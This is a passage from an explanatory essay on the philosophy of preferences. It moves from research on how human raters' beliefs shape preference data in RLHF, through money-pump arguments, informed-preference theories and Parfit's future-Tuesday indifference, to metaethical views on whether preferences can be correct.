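All of this depends on knowing what raters believe. Like the economist who stipulates the odds for Gus, Lang and Forré separate beliefs from values by getting the beliefs from a source other than the ratings. They accept that developers will never have an exact list of what a rater notices, but they prove that a broader model is enough if it can represent everything the true model can and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building one from the internal workings of large AI models, which may already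 represent most of the concepts people use. They leave this to future experiments, and a broader model may leave more ambiguity.

### What raters think a system can do

A rater can see exactly what a system did and still misjudge what it will do next. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. A rater who thinks the car will drive perfectly prefers the cliff road because it saves time. If the car is clumsier than she thinks, training it on her answer may send it off the cliff. Another rater who cares about speed and safety just as much as she does may prefer the inland road because he doubts the car's abilities. His preference is derived partly from that doubt, but a developer could easily mistake it for a basic preference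 for caution.

Dandekar and colleagues argue that raters should judge each action by how well the system could perform after training, not by how well a perfect system would. They tested this in a simulated grid with a goal and two cliffs. The agent sometimes moved at random, and the simulated raters had different beliefs about how often. The table shows the agent's average score after training.

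| Raters think the agent moves at random | Never does | 10% of the time | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% of the time | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Raters' beliefs about an agent clearly affected its score. Accurate beliefs gave the best score for three of the four agents, but the agent that moved at random 10% of the time did better with raters who thought it was perfect. For the agents that moved at random more often, accurate beliefs helped only modestly.

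The researchers also proved a limit on the loss in an idealised case where ratings are perfectly consistent. If a rater misjudges the value of one action by δ, and each step into the future counts γ times as much as the one before, the system loses at most δ/(1 − γ). With a γ of 0.9, a misjudgement of 1 could lead to a loss of up to 10. The proof doesn't cover systems that generalise from one situation to another, in which a single mistake can spread to other situations.

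To test whether real people's ratings depend on such beliefs, Dandekar and colleagues showed one group a video of a simulated car driving well and another group a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. A third group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. The car drove legally in both clips of each pair, but faster in one and more cautiously in the other. After removing people who failed attention checks, the researchers had 46 people in each group.

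People who saw the crashes favoured the cautious clips more than people who saw the good driving did, by a small but statistically significant margin (p = 0.015). Neither group differed significantly from people who saw no video. The analysis used only answers that people gave with extreme confidence.

But the crash video may also have changed people's values, by making them care more about road safety. When the researchers asked both groups what the car still needed to learn, the crash group's answers suggested a lower opinion of its driving. This is evidence that their beliefs changed, but it doesn't show that their values stayed the same.

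Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters recordings of how the current system behaves before asking for their preferences, and repeating this as training continues. They add that the recordings must be representative, since a developer that left out crashes could use the same method to get the ratings it wanted.

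## Preferences that fail by the person's own standards

A person may want something that she would stop wanting on reflection. She might drop the preference if she learned a fact, noticed that it conflicts with her other preferences, or found out what her options are really like. A critic can fault such a preference without claiming to know what is good for her, because the standard comes from her own beliefs and wants.

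### Preferences that rest on false beliefs

The mildest criticism of a preference is that it rests on a mistake of fact, in one of the two ways Hume allowed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who prefers fluoride toothpaste because she thinks fluoride prevents tooth decay. If she stopped believing this, she would have no reason to keep the preference. A preference can also depend on a belief about something that its object doesn't cause. How much she wants to win a holiday in Florida depends on the weather she expects there, although winning won't change the weather.

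A person can keep a preference after correcting a false belief behind it. Ana, for example, would still support the flood barrier if the chance of a flood turned out to be 0.35 rather than 0.4. So a critic who finds a false belief behind a preference also has to show that the person would give up the preference if they knew the truth.

Some preferences also outlast the beliefs that produced them. Suppose a resident buys bottled water after a flood because she thinks the tap water is contaminated. The water company convinces her that the tap water is safe, but she keeps buying bottled water. If she has come to like the taste, she has a new reason. But if she still wants only safe, cheap water, her preference fails by her own standards. In *Can a Humean be moderate?*, Broome (1993) describes this as one of two kinds of criticism that moderate followers of Hume accept. If someone prefers the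 result of one action to that of another, and doesn't otherwise care which action she takes, it is irrational for her to prefer the second action.

### The money pump

The other kind of criticism concerns preferences that conflict with each other, which can happen even when all of a person's beliefs are true. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines an academic in 1955 who can have one of three jobs:

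- A: full professor, $5,000 a year
- B: associate professor, $5,500 a year
- C: assistant professor, $6,000 a year

She prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the better title costs her only $500 in salary. But she prefers C to A, because C pays $1,000 more. Her preferences therefore form a cycle. Suppose she has a contract for A, and the dean charges her $1 each time she swaps to a job she prefers.

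| Swap | Gives up | Gets | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | $1 |
| 2 | C | B | $2 |
| 3 | B | A | $3 |

She now has the job she started with and is $3 poorer, and the dean can offer the same swaps again. Philosophers call this a money pump. Frank Ramsey had the basic idea, and Donald Davidson and colleagues developed it in 1955. The argument assumes that she would always pay some amount for the next swap, however much she has already paid. That seems fair for small sums, because if she wouldn't pay even a cent for the job she supposedly prefers, she hardly prefers it.

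The argument shows that something is wrong with the three preferences as a set, but it doesn't show which of them is wrong. Reversing any one of them would leave a consistent ranking:

- If she comes to prefer B to A, her ranking is B, C, A.
- If she comes to prefer C to B, it is C, A, B.
- If she comes to prefer A to C, it is A, B, C.

A dean could not use any of these rankings to pump money out of her. To choose among them, she has to ask which of the three comparisons she is least sure of, and she may decide that she has been giving titles too much or too little weight.

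The money pump argument also works only against preferences that form a circle. Decision theorists usually require preferences to be transitive, so that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Someone who had the first two preferences but was indifferent between A and C would break this rule without having circular preferences. Mongin (2012) points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that the classic argument doesn't cover such cases, though Gustafsson has tried to extend it to them by replacing the options with lotteries.

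### Seeing the pump coming

An obvious objection is that the academic would notice what the dean was doing. If she knows all three offers in advance, she can work backwards from the last. She would accept the third offer, so accepting the second would leave her with A and $3 less. She would rather stop at C, having paid $1. She therefore makes the first swap, refuses the second and ends up with a job she prefers to the one she had.

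Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, found a pump that works even on people who think ahead, provided the exploiter is persistent. But reasoning backwards through such a scheme means assuming that she would still trust herself to choose rationally after making an irrational choice. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid this assumption by using offers that end the game as soon as she makes the choice that backward reasoning recommends. In one such scheme, the academic has A and knows that the dean will make up to three offers, stopping as soon as she accepts one:

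1. She can pay $1 to keep A.
2. If she refuses, she can swap A for B.
3. If she refuses again, she can swap A for C.

At the third offer, she would take C because she prefers it to A. Refusing the second offer would therefore get her C, so she would take B, which she prefers. Refusing the first offer would then get her B, and she would rather have A, even with $1 less, so she pays the dollar. She could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers, but her own preferences prevented this.

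She might reply that she would decide to refuse every offer and stick to that. Gustafsson answers that she would then be choosing A at the third offer while preferring C. If making the plan changes what she prefers, she escapes only by giving up part of the circle, and so concedes that it was at fault. The second answer is more convincing than the first, since people often keep to a plan against a passing preference and are glad of it later. But she can't use her preferences to choose a plan, because she prefers a plan that ends with C to one that ends with A, one that ends with B to one that ends with C, and one that ends with A to one that ends with B.

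Other critics say that losing money is irrelevant, because her preferences would be just as circular if she avoided the dean. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Synchronic and Diachronic*, argues that a newer version of the pump, designed to escape such objections, faces similar ones. Gustafsson replies that whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on whom she happens to meet. This seems right, but it means the pump only exposes the fault. The fault is there as soon as she has to pick one of the three jobs, because whichever she picks, she prefers another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people also have preferences about things they can't choose between, such as the results of a lottery, and circular preferences about those would do less harm.

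### Describing the outcomes more finely

The academic could also defend herself by saying that getting A back after paying for it is a different outcome from having kept it all along, so she never returned to where she started. John Broome argued that this sort of defence is always available, and that its availability is a serious problem for followers of Hume.

Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, sets out Broome's example of a traveller called Maurice. Given a choice between Rome and staying at home, Maurice stays at home. Given a choice between Rome and mountaineering, he goes to Rome. But given a choice between mountaineering and staying at home, he goes mountaineering, because he would feel like a coward if he stayed behind. When the alternative is Rome, nobody could call him a coward for staying at home. Maurice therefore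 has four outcomes in mind, and he ranks them like this:

1. Staying at home when he could have gone to Rome
2. Going to Rome
3. Going mountaineering
4. Staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering

This ranking is not circular, and the explanation is sensible. Amartya Sen gave a similar case of a guest who prefers a big apple to an orange and an orange to a small apple, but chooses the small apple over the big one to leave the better apple for her host.

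But anyone can do this. The academic can distinguish "A when the alternative is B" from "A when the alternative is C", and say that she likes the first more. If every outcome includes a description of what else was on offer, no outcome appears in two different choices, so no pattern of choices can be circular. The requirement that preferences be transitive would then not rule out any choices a person could make.

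Broome saw two ways to prevent this. We could count two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Or we could let people describe outcomes as finely as they like, but require them to be indifferent between outcomes that differ only in trivial ways. Under both rules, certain preferences are irrational in themselves, such as preferring a job merely because a different one was also on offer. A moderate Humean can't accept this, because she thinks only combinations of preferences can be irrational. Broome concluded that she "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean", where an extreme Humean would accept any pattern of choices.

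James Dreier tried to save the moderate position by asking what Maurice cares about. If Maurice minds what staying at home would mean when the mountains are on offer, he can keep his preferences. If he hasn't noticed that his preferences form a circle, or doesn't care about the difference, they are irrational. Dreier tested this by asking whether Maurice would prefer staying at home, when the alternative was Rome, to going mountaineering. Maurice can have an opinion about that choice even though nobody could offer it to him.

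Mamou objects with the example of Mauricette, who makes the same three choices for a different reason. She loves skiing more than staying at home and loves Rome more than skiing, but she gets homesick in Rome if she could have stayed at home. Her choices seem as sensible as Maurice's, yet she would fail Dreier's test because what matters to her is how she feels about Rome. Dreier could ask her about Rome instead, but he would have to either know in advance which comparison to ask about or ask about all of them.

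Mamou's own answer is that decision theory starts from a list of everything the person cares about and doesn't cover how to draw up the list. Broome's argument therefore doesn't threaten a moderate Humean who only makes claims about preferences over a given list. But this mostly moves the problem to the choice of list, because somebody still has to say whether Maurice may use his, and Mamou accepts that a case against Hume could succeed there. Gustafsson takes the opposite position. His money pumps rely on a rule like Broome's first one, and he acknowledges that this goes beyond a purely formal theory of rationality.

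Dreier's question is still the right one to ask when criticising preferences by a person's own standards. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people chose between programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600. When the choice was between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving everybody, most chose to save the 200. When it was between 400 certain deaths and a one-third chance that nobody would die, most chose the gamble. The two choices are the same unless people care about the difference between being saved and not dying. Most people would probably say that they don't, and if so, they can't consistently keep both answers. Someone who insisted that she did care would be very odd, but she wouldn't be failing by her own standards.

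### What a person would want if she knew more

A person can have consistent preferences and no false beliefs and still know very little about her options. Suppose Hilda, who has lived by the river all her life, turns down a job abroad. She isn't wrong about anything, but she has only a faint idea of what living abroad would be like. Several philosophers have proposed that the preferences that count are a person's informed preferences, the ones she would have if she were fully informed and reasoning well. Their proposals differ on who has to be informed and what that person's preferences are about.

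| Philosopher | Which preferences count |
|---|---|
| Richard Brandt | Those that would survive repeated, vivid reflection on the available facts |
| John Harsanyi | Those she would have with all the relevant facts, the most careful reasoning and a calm state of mind |
| Peter Railton | What a fully informed version of her would want her actual self to want |
| Michael Smith | What a fully rational version of her would want her actual self to do |

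Brandt called his process "cognitive psychotherapy". Loeb (1995) explains in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* that full-information theories are attractive because they tie a person's good to her own motivations. If her good had nothing to do with anything she could want, it would be hard to see why she should care about it.

Murphy (1999) compares the accounts by how much information they require and whether they appeal to desires about desires. The second point matters because an informed person often wants different things for herself than she would want for someone who knows less. A version of Ana who already knew everything about the river wouldn't want to hire a hydrologist, but that doesn't mean the real Ana shouldn't hire one. Railton and Smith avoid this problem by treating the informed person as an adviser, who can want the real Ana to hire a hydrologist without needing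 one herself.

Smith's account is also about what people have reason to do, not about what makes their lives go well, and he expected fully rational people to converge on the same desires about what to do in the same circumstances. If he is right, Ana and Carla would agree about how much flood damage matters once they were both fully rational. Railton's account doesn't require this convergence, so Ana's adviser could disagree with Carla's.

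### Lives that are hard to compare

To advise Hilda, her informed self would have to know what it would be like to stay by the river and to go abroad. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this is unworkable. *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of the dispute posted by the writer Gwern on the forum LessWrong, describes the two ways Sobel considered for acquiring this knowledge.

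If the adviser lived the lives one after another, then after forty years abroad she couldn't find out what it is like never to have left. If she instead forgot each life before starting the next and got all her memories back at the end, she might remember that she pitied emigrants when she lived by the river, and that when she lived abroad she pitied people who had stayed at home. She couldn't work out which judgement to trust just from having lived both lives. According to Murphy, Sobel thought that the limitations such an adviser lacks "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

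Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, raises a similar doubt about the ideal of a "birds-eye point of view" on our possible lives. Whether someone can appreciate a life depends partly on her temperament and commitments. A hermit's love of silence helps her see what is good about being a hermit, but makes her a poor judge of life as a politician. It isn't clear that one person could have the temperament for both lives, and an adviser with no temperament wouldn't care about either.

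Defenders have several replies. Gerald Beaulieu holds that a good enough memory would let the adviser appreciate each point of view without having all of them at once. Anton Tupa argues that knowing what an experience is like is just more information, so the adviser needn't adopt Hilda's outlook to judge her life. Stephen Campbell accepts that the comparisons would be rough, but points out that people make rough comparisons all the time, even between flavours of ice cream.

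Campbell's reply is the most useful one, because many comparisons don't need a perfect adviser. A commenter on Gwern's post imagines Alice spending a day reading a good book and Bob spending it being beaten up by angry baboons. Nobody needs to live both days to know which is better. Sobel's argument is a serious problem for the claim that informed preferences rank every possible life, but it leaves room for a more modest theory based only on what Hilda would want if she knew rather more than she does now. Murphy also says that a less demanding standard of information might avoid the objection.

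The order in which people learn things creates a related difficulty. An adviser who lived by the river first might find life abroad exciting, while one who lived abroad first might find life there ordinary and the river peaceful. David Velleman objected to Brandt that the same facts can be vivid in different ways. A table of flood depths, a photograph of a ruined kitchen and an hour with the family who owned it may all convey what a flood does, but they may not move Hilda equally. If her final preference depends on which of these she encounters, there may be no single thing she would want if fully informed.

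One answer, which another commenter on Gwern's post suggests, is to consider every reasonable way of informing her. If all the informed Hildas would recommend the same life, she has a clear informed preference. If some would recommend one life and some the other, neither is better for her. The commenter compares this with baldness, where a good definition shouldn't draw a sharp line between two nearly identical heads. The reply works, but the informed Hildas are most likely to disagree about big choices between very different lives, which are the choices people most want advice on.

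### Whether the informed self is a stranger

Even if Hilda's informed self had a clear opinion, Hilda might ask why it should matter to her, since someone who remembered hundreds of lives would hardly resemble her. *Against utilitarianism* mentions Sobel's suggestion that such a being might find the real person so pathetic that it wished her dead. Gwern dismisses this as giving human feelings to an abstract ideal. But Railton's account requires the informed self to have some desires about the actual one, so it needs an explanation of where those desires come from.

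The objection is more serious for these theories than for others, because they were supposed to stop a person's good from being alien to her. According to Norlin's (1995) review of her article, Rosati argues that what is good for someone has to connect with what she cares about. Rosati also thought that the theories give too much authority to a person's current motives. Hilda might be timid and wish she were braver, and an adviser who started from her timid desires could miss that wish. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that the wish to be braver is itself one of her motives, so the adviser can take it into account.

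Philosophers call a wish of this kind a second-order preference, because it is a preference about preferences. An addict who would prefer not to want cigarettes has one too, and some philosophers think this is enough to fault the craving. But a conflict between the two levels, like the money pump, doesn't show which preference to give up. Someone whose parents taught her to be ashamed of dancing may wish she didn't enjoy it, and the better solution might be to lose the shame.

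In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) proposes to keep the adviser from becoming a stranger by limiting her advice by the information she could reliably convey to the person she is advising. If she has come to love life abroad through experiences she can't describe, she can't reasonably want Hilda to want it on that basis alone. This fits how people treat real advisers. Hilda would listen to a friend who described living abroad, but she wouldn't emigrate just because the friend assured her that she would understand one day.

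A commenter on Gwern's post quotes the philosopher David Enoch, who compares informed preferences with a watch to question why we should improve people's information at all. Keeping the battery charged makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch made it three o'clock by pointing to three, a flat battery would do no harm. Similarly, if a person's preferences detect what is good for her, she should form them in good conditions. But if a thing is good for her because she prefers it, it isn't obvious why her informed preferences should count for more than her actual ones.

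Hilda can partly answer this for herself. Whether she wants the job or her house depends on what they turn out to be like. She already wants to know what she is choosing, as Ana does when she pays for a hydrologist, so forming a preference in ignorance goes against something she wants. This gives her a reason to find out more about living abroad, but probably not a reason to care about an adviser who has lived every possible life.

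### When experience changes a preference

People often have to choose before they know what an option is like, and they may mispredict how satisfied they will be with it. In 2018 the economist Hunt Allcott and three colleagues recruited about 2,700 American Facebook users and asked how much money each would want in exchange for giving up Facebook for four weeks. They paid a randomly chosen group of those who would accept $102 or less to give it up, then compared this group with people who kept using Facebook as usual.

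People who gave up Facebook gained about an hour a day. They spent more time with friends and family, but also more time watching television alone, and they knew less about the news. Their reported well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th to about the 54th percentile. Several weeks after the experiment, they were still using Facebook's mobile app roughly a fifth less than the comparison group. The payment they wanted for staying off Facebook longer had fallen by up to 14%.

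This would make sense if they had overestimated how much they would miss it. If so, their old preference was partly based on a false prediction, and it failed in the same way as a preference for useless toothpaste. But the value they put on Facebook fell only modestly after a month without it, even though they felt slightly better. They may have cared about things that a well-being survey doesn't measure, such as following the news. The experiment also left out everyone who wanted more than $102, so it can't show how the most attached users would have reacted.

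The same numbers would also fit if they had lost a habit and hadn't predicted anything wrongly. Someone who stops taking sugar in her tea often finds after a month that she no longer likes it sweet, but she wasn't wrong to like it before. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that economists could explain much of what looks like a change in taste, including habits and addictions, by changes in information, prices and income, with underlying preferences staying the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that this covers every case, since hunger, hormones and growing up all seem to change what people want as well as what they know.

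Even when a person has tried both options, their later preference may not settle which is better. In one of Bykvist's cases in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, if you marry, you will develop such high standards for marriage that you wish you were single, and if you stay single, your standards will be lower and you will wish you were married. In another, you will come to prefer whichever life you choose, so your later preference can't help you decide between them.

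People don't always trust the preferences they develop later. The philosopher Elijah Millgram describes a car salesman who trains himself to love the useless accessories he has to sell. When he loses his job and the dealer offers him a car with all of them, he turns the accessories down because he remembers why he came to want them.

A change in preference after experience isn't enough to show that the old preference was wrong. It helps to ask what the person learned. If someone who gave up Facebook says she expected to lose touch with her friends and didn't, she can point to a mistake behind her old preference. If she can say only that she no longer feels like using it, her tastes may just have changed.

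## Whether a preference can be right or wrong about what is good

Ana counts a flood as a loss of 100 and Carla counts it as a loss of 60. Suppose both councillors know every relevant fact, have consistent preferences and would not change their minds however long they thought. Neither fails by her own standards, but one of them might still be wrong about how bad a flood is.

Hume would have denied that a preference can be right or wrong about what is good, because he thought that desires don't represent anything and so can't be mistaken. Informed-preference accounts give no grounds for faulting either councillor, unless Smith was right that fully rational people would all want the same things. A critic who says that Carla cares too little about floods needs a standard that doesn't depend on what Carla wants.

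### Brentano on correct preference

Franz Brentano, who taught philosophy in Vienna, proposed such a standard in an 1889 lecture, *The Origin of Our Knowledge of Right and Wrong*. He used "love" and "hate" for all attitudes for and against things, and thought these attitudes could be correct or incorrect, just as accepting or rejecting a statement can be. On his view, a thing is good if it is correct to love it, and one thing is better than another if it is correct to prefer it for its own sake. Anyone who prefers the worse thing has an incorrect preference, even if all her beliefs are true.

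Brentano imagined creatures who like different tastes and smells than we do, and who also love error and hate insight for their own sake. He thought we would accept their tastes but call their love of error perverse. He believed we can tell the difference because some of our preferences come with a direct awareness that they are correct, much as we can see that a simple sum is right.

Brentano's account works best where nobody disagrees. If Ana finds it obvious that a flood is more than three times as bad as paying for the barrier, and Carla finds it obvious that it is only twice as bad, Brentano has to say that at least one of them lacks real insight, but he gives them no way to find out which.

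Later philosophers kept the idea of a correct preference but dropped the special awareness. According to fitting-attitude theories, which A. C. Ewing helped to develop in the 1940s, to be good is to be something it is fitting to favour. Other attitudes seem to work similarly. Fear, for example, fits a charging tiger but not a harmless spider. Someone who knows the spider is harmless may still fear it, and her fear is unfitting even though she has no false belief. If preferences are like fear in this respect, Hume's argument fails, because an attitude can be wrong for its object without representing it.

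### A demon who rewards the wrong preference

Suppose a demon will torture Ana's neighbours unless she comes to prefer a saucer of mud, for its own sake, to a glass of clean water. She has an excellent reason to prefer the mud, but the mud is clearly no better than the water. This is a problem for the view that a thing is better whenever people have good reason to prefer it. Philosophers call it the wrong kind of reason problem.

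The usual reply is that the demon's threat is a reason to have the preference, but it doesn't count in favour of the mud. People make the same distinction about beliefs. If a millionaire offers Ana a fortune to believe that the Earth is flat, the offer gives her a reason to acquire the belief (by hypnosis, perhaps), but no evidence about the shape of the Earth.

The distinction between the right and wrong kinds of reason is hard to state exactly. A reason can concern the object of an attitude, rather than the attitude itself, and still be the wrong kind. Suppose the demon wants Ana to admire him for his determination to punish anyone who doesn't admire him. His determination is a fact about him, the object of her admiration, but it is still the wrong kind of reason to think him admirable. A fitting-attitude theorist also can't define the right reasons as those that bear on whether a thing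 is good, because she is using reasons to explain what "good" means.

The problem also arises for beliefs, and nobody concludes from the millionaire's offer that beliefs can't be correct. But a belief about the Earth's shape is correct if it matches that shape, while fitting-attitude theorists still have to say what makes a preference fitting.

### Indifference to future Tuesdays

The philosopher Derek Parfit invented the best-known example of a preference that seems mistaken even though the person who has it knows all the facts. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he described a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about those on future Tuesdays. He would rather suffer agony next Tuesday than the mildest pain on any other day. When Tuesday arrives, he minds what is happening to him as much as anyone would.

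Parfit's argument has roughly these steps:

1. The man makes no mistake of fact or logic. He knows that the pain will hurt, and that he will be the one who feels it.
2. Pain on a Tuesday differs from the same pain on a Wednesday only in its date.
3. The date gives him no reason to care less about the pain.
4. A preference is irrational if it depends on a difference that gives no reason for it.
5. The man's preference is therefore irrational, although it doesn't rest on any error in his beliefs.

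Step 1 is true because Parfit made it part of the story, but the man may still fail by his own standards. Suppose it is Monday, and he is due to have a mild pain on Wednesday. He would pay a dollar to have agony on Tuesday instead. Once the agony begins, he would pay another dollar to stop it and have Wednesday's mild pain after all. He ends up with the same mild pain, but he has also suffered some agony and spent two dollars. His preferences on Monday and Tuesday conflict, so even a follower of Hume could criticise them. To find out whether his indifference is a mistake in itself, we have to imagine that it never changes.

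Such a man would be consistent. We could represent his preferences by multiplying the badness of each pain by 0 on Tuesdays and by 1 on all other days. He would then prefer agony with a badness of 100 on a Tuesday, which counts for 0, to a pinprick with a badness of 1 on a Wednesday, which counts for 1.

The argument now depends on step 3. Parfit thought that the man draws an arbitrary line between pains that are alike. But a follower of Hume will ask what makes the line arbitrary. The man cares about dates, so the line doesn't seem arbitrary to him, and if reasons come from what people care about, the date does give him a reason.

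Parfit (1984) also imagined Proximus, who cares more about the near future simply because it is nearer, even when he knows the facts and is thinking clearly. Many people are a little like Proximus when they put off going to the dentist. Anyone who condemns the other man for ignoring a pain because of its date has to either explain why Proximus may ignore a pain because it is far off or condemn Proximus too.

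### Street's reply

The American philosopher Sharon Street defended the man in a 2009 paper. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, describes the two versions of him she considered. If his preferences change at midnight, it is almost as if a new person takes over his body each Tuesday, and on Monday he is plotting against somebody else. If his preferences never change, he is indifferent to the pain even while it is happening.

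Street calls the man in this second version Indy, and supposes that some odd course of evolution made him detached from pain on Tuesdays. He still feels the pain on those days but stays calm, like a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals. Described this way, he doesn't seem irrational.

The post's objection is that Indy isn't really indifferent to Tuesdays. In a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that pain had stopped bothering him. He prefers to have pain on days when he won't suffer from it, as anybody would.

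The post separates the two preferences by offering Indy a choice. A machine can give him moderate suffering on Wednesday or the complete experience of intense suffering on Tuesday, if necessary by making him believe it is Wednesday so that he doesn't become detached. If he is truly indifferent to future Tuesdays, he will choose the intense suffering, but then he no longer looks reasonable. If he chooses the moderate suffering, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays.

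This is a good objection to using Indy as a test case, but it doesn't identify the mistake made by a man who would choose the intense suffering. The post says only that he seems as irrational as ever. Street could agree that he is bizarre and that nobody would want to be like him, and still ask what he has got wrong. Whether we should conclude that he is mistaken then depends on how much weight we give a very strong intuition that a theory like hers can't accommodate.

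### The agony argument

In *On What Matters*, Parfit used the same intuition against what Kirchin (2017), in *Reading Parfit*, calls subjective theories of reasons. On these theories, what a person has most reason to do depends only on her desires and aims, or on those she would have if better informed. On objective theories, it depends only on the facts, such as which career would do the most good.

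Parfit argues that subjective theories are false because everyone has a reason now to avoid future agony, and these theories cannot explain why someone who doesn't now care about that agony has this reason. Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, agrees that everyone has this reason but holds that subjective theories can explain it. He notes that the reason to avoid agony is much harder to deny than a universal reason to be moral, which many subjectivists are happy to give up.

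Sobel's reply uses Parfit's own account of pain. Parfit thought that it is bad to have a sensation one dislikes, but that no sensation is bad in itself. He also thought that the dislike is not a response to any reason. The badness of agony therefore depends on an attitude of the person in agony, which is the kind of thing subjectivists appeal to.

Parfit answered that disliking a sensation isn't a desire. People can dislike only sensations they are having now, but they can desire things in the future, and desires, unlike dislikes, can be fulfilled. Sobel thinks these points show only that a dislike differs from the desire to be rid of the disliked sensation. The dislike might still be another sort of desire, and it would have special authority, because nobody is better informed about what a sensation is like than the person who has it.

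The harder question is why Tuesday's dislike should count on Monday. Parfit assumed that subjectivists may count only a person's present desires, or those he would now have after informed deliberation. Sobel finds this definition surprisingly narrow. A subjectivist who also counts later dislikes can say that the man has a reason to avoid agony on Tuesday, because he will hate it when it comes.

That is a good defence of a broader subjectivism, but it helps Hume's followers less than it seems to. The man doesn't care on Monday about what he will dislike on Tuesday. To say that he has a reason anyway, the subjectivist needs a rule that later attitudes count whether or not the man cares about them now, and that rule doesn't come from his present point of view. The defence also provides no argument against a man who would stay indifferent throughout Tuesday.

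### What "correct" could mean

Philosophers often mean different things by a "correct" preference. The table shows what each of five positions implies about someone who says Carla minds floods too little.

| Position | What it takes for the speaker to be right | Could a coherent, informed preference be mistaken? |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | Carla's preference fails to match a truth about what is better, which doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes | Yes |
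| Constructivism | Her preference conflicts with what follows from her commitments as an agent | Only if every agent has certain commitments |
| Expressivism | Nothing has to match; the speaker is expressing opposition to Carla's preference | Yes, in the mouth of anyone who opposes it |
| Relativism | Her preference breaks the relevant standards, such as the speaker's own | Yes, by some standards but not by others |
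| Error theory | Nothing could make the speaker right, because there are no such truths | No, and it couldn't be correct either |

Street is a constructivist. According to Schwartz and Velasco (2018), in *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism*, the view's core idea is that claims about what people ought to do are made true by their practical commitments. Street thinks these commitments can vary without limit, so she can't fault the man who ignores Tuesdays as long as he is coherent. Kantians think that every agent has some commitments just by being an agent. If one of these is to care about one's whole future, the man is mistaken, but Kantians have to show that he couldn't act without that commitment.

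The philosophers Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard are the leading expressivists. For Gibbard, to judge that the man ought to avoid agony on Tuesday is roughly to plan to avoid it if one were in his position. Gibbard can therefore call the man's preference mistaken without claiming that it misrepresents anything.

Blackburn wanted expressivists to be able to say almost everything that realists say, including "I might be wrong". He explained this as the thought that some improvement, such as more information or more imagination, might lead the speaker to give up her attitude. The philosopher Andy Egan objected in 2007 that this gives each speaker an odd privilege. Ana can say that Carla's attitude would survive every improvement and is still wrong. But Ana can't sensibly suspect this of her own attitude, because on Blackburn's account she could be wrong only if some improvement would lead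 her to give it up. Realists avoid this problem because they think the truth about floods doesn't depend on what either councillor would end up thinking.

Relativists have to explain how people with different standards can disagree. Tersman notes that two people who share a standard can contradict each other about what it permits, but that people with different standards may both be right. Some relativists therefore borrow Stevenson's idea that people with different standards disagree in attitude.

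### Faultless disagreement

In what the philosopher Max Kölbel called faultless disagreement, one person believes something, another believes the opposite, and neither has made a mistake. A dispute about ice cream may seem to be like this. There is a short argument that faultless disagreement is impossible. Suppose Ana believes that chocolate is tastier than vanilla and Ben believes that it isn't. Ben is mistaken if chocolate is tastier, and Ana is mistaken if it isn't, so one of them must be at fault.

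Kölbel avoids the argument's conclusion by making truth relative to a person's perspective. The claim that chocolate is tastier is true from Ana's perspective and false from Ben's, and a person makes a mistake only if she believes something that isn't true from her own perspective. So Ana and Ben disagree about a single claim, but neither is mistaken. Tersman points out that anyone listening to them must still say that at most one of them is right, because the listener has to judge by a single set of standards.

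By contrast, Rast (2024), in *Better-Making Properties and the Objectivity of Value Disagreement*, denies that such people disagree about values. He thinks one thing is really better than another only if it has a property that the other lacks and that makes it better. A kitchen knife may be better because it is sharper, or a phone because its battery lasts 24 hours instead of 8. Anyone with a working sense of smell can recognise chocolate ice cream, so its flavour is an objective property too. But if Ana calls it better only because she prefers the flavour, she is reporting a preference, and Ben has nothing to contradict.

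David Enoch has a useful test for separating tastes from moral views. A child says he is glad he hates spinach, because if he liked it he would eat it, and it's disgusting. This is funny because spinach wouldn't be disgusting to him if he liked it. A woman says she is glad she wasn't brought up to approve of slavery, because then she would have approved of it, and it's wrong. This isn't funny, because she thinks slavery would have been wrong even if she had approved of it.

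By this test, most people treat Ana's dispute with Carla as more than a difference of taste. If Carla moved to the riverside and began to mind floods more, she probably wouldn't say that floods had only now become bad. But the test shows only what people mean, not whether they are right. An error theorist agrees that people who condemn slavery intend to state an objective truth, but thinks no such truth exists.

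Rast argues that much of the disagreement between people like Ana and Carla is nevertheless factual. They can find out whether the barrier would protect the riverside streets, and he thinks that even deciding which properties make an option better requires comparing theories on their merits, as scientists do. He is surely right about the barrier, but the second claim is less convincing, because Ana's and Carla's theories may be equally simple and coherent. The man who ignores Tuesdays could also say that happening on a Tuesday is the property that makes agony that day better than a pinprick on Wednesday. Rast says that his position is compatible with moral scepticism, so it cannot by itself show that the man is wrong.

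### The argument from disagreement

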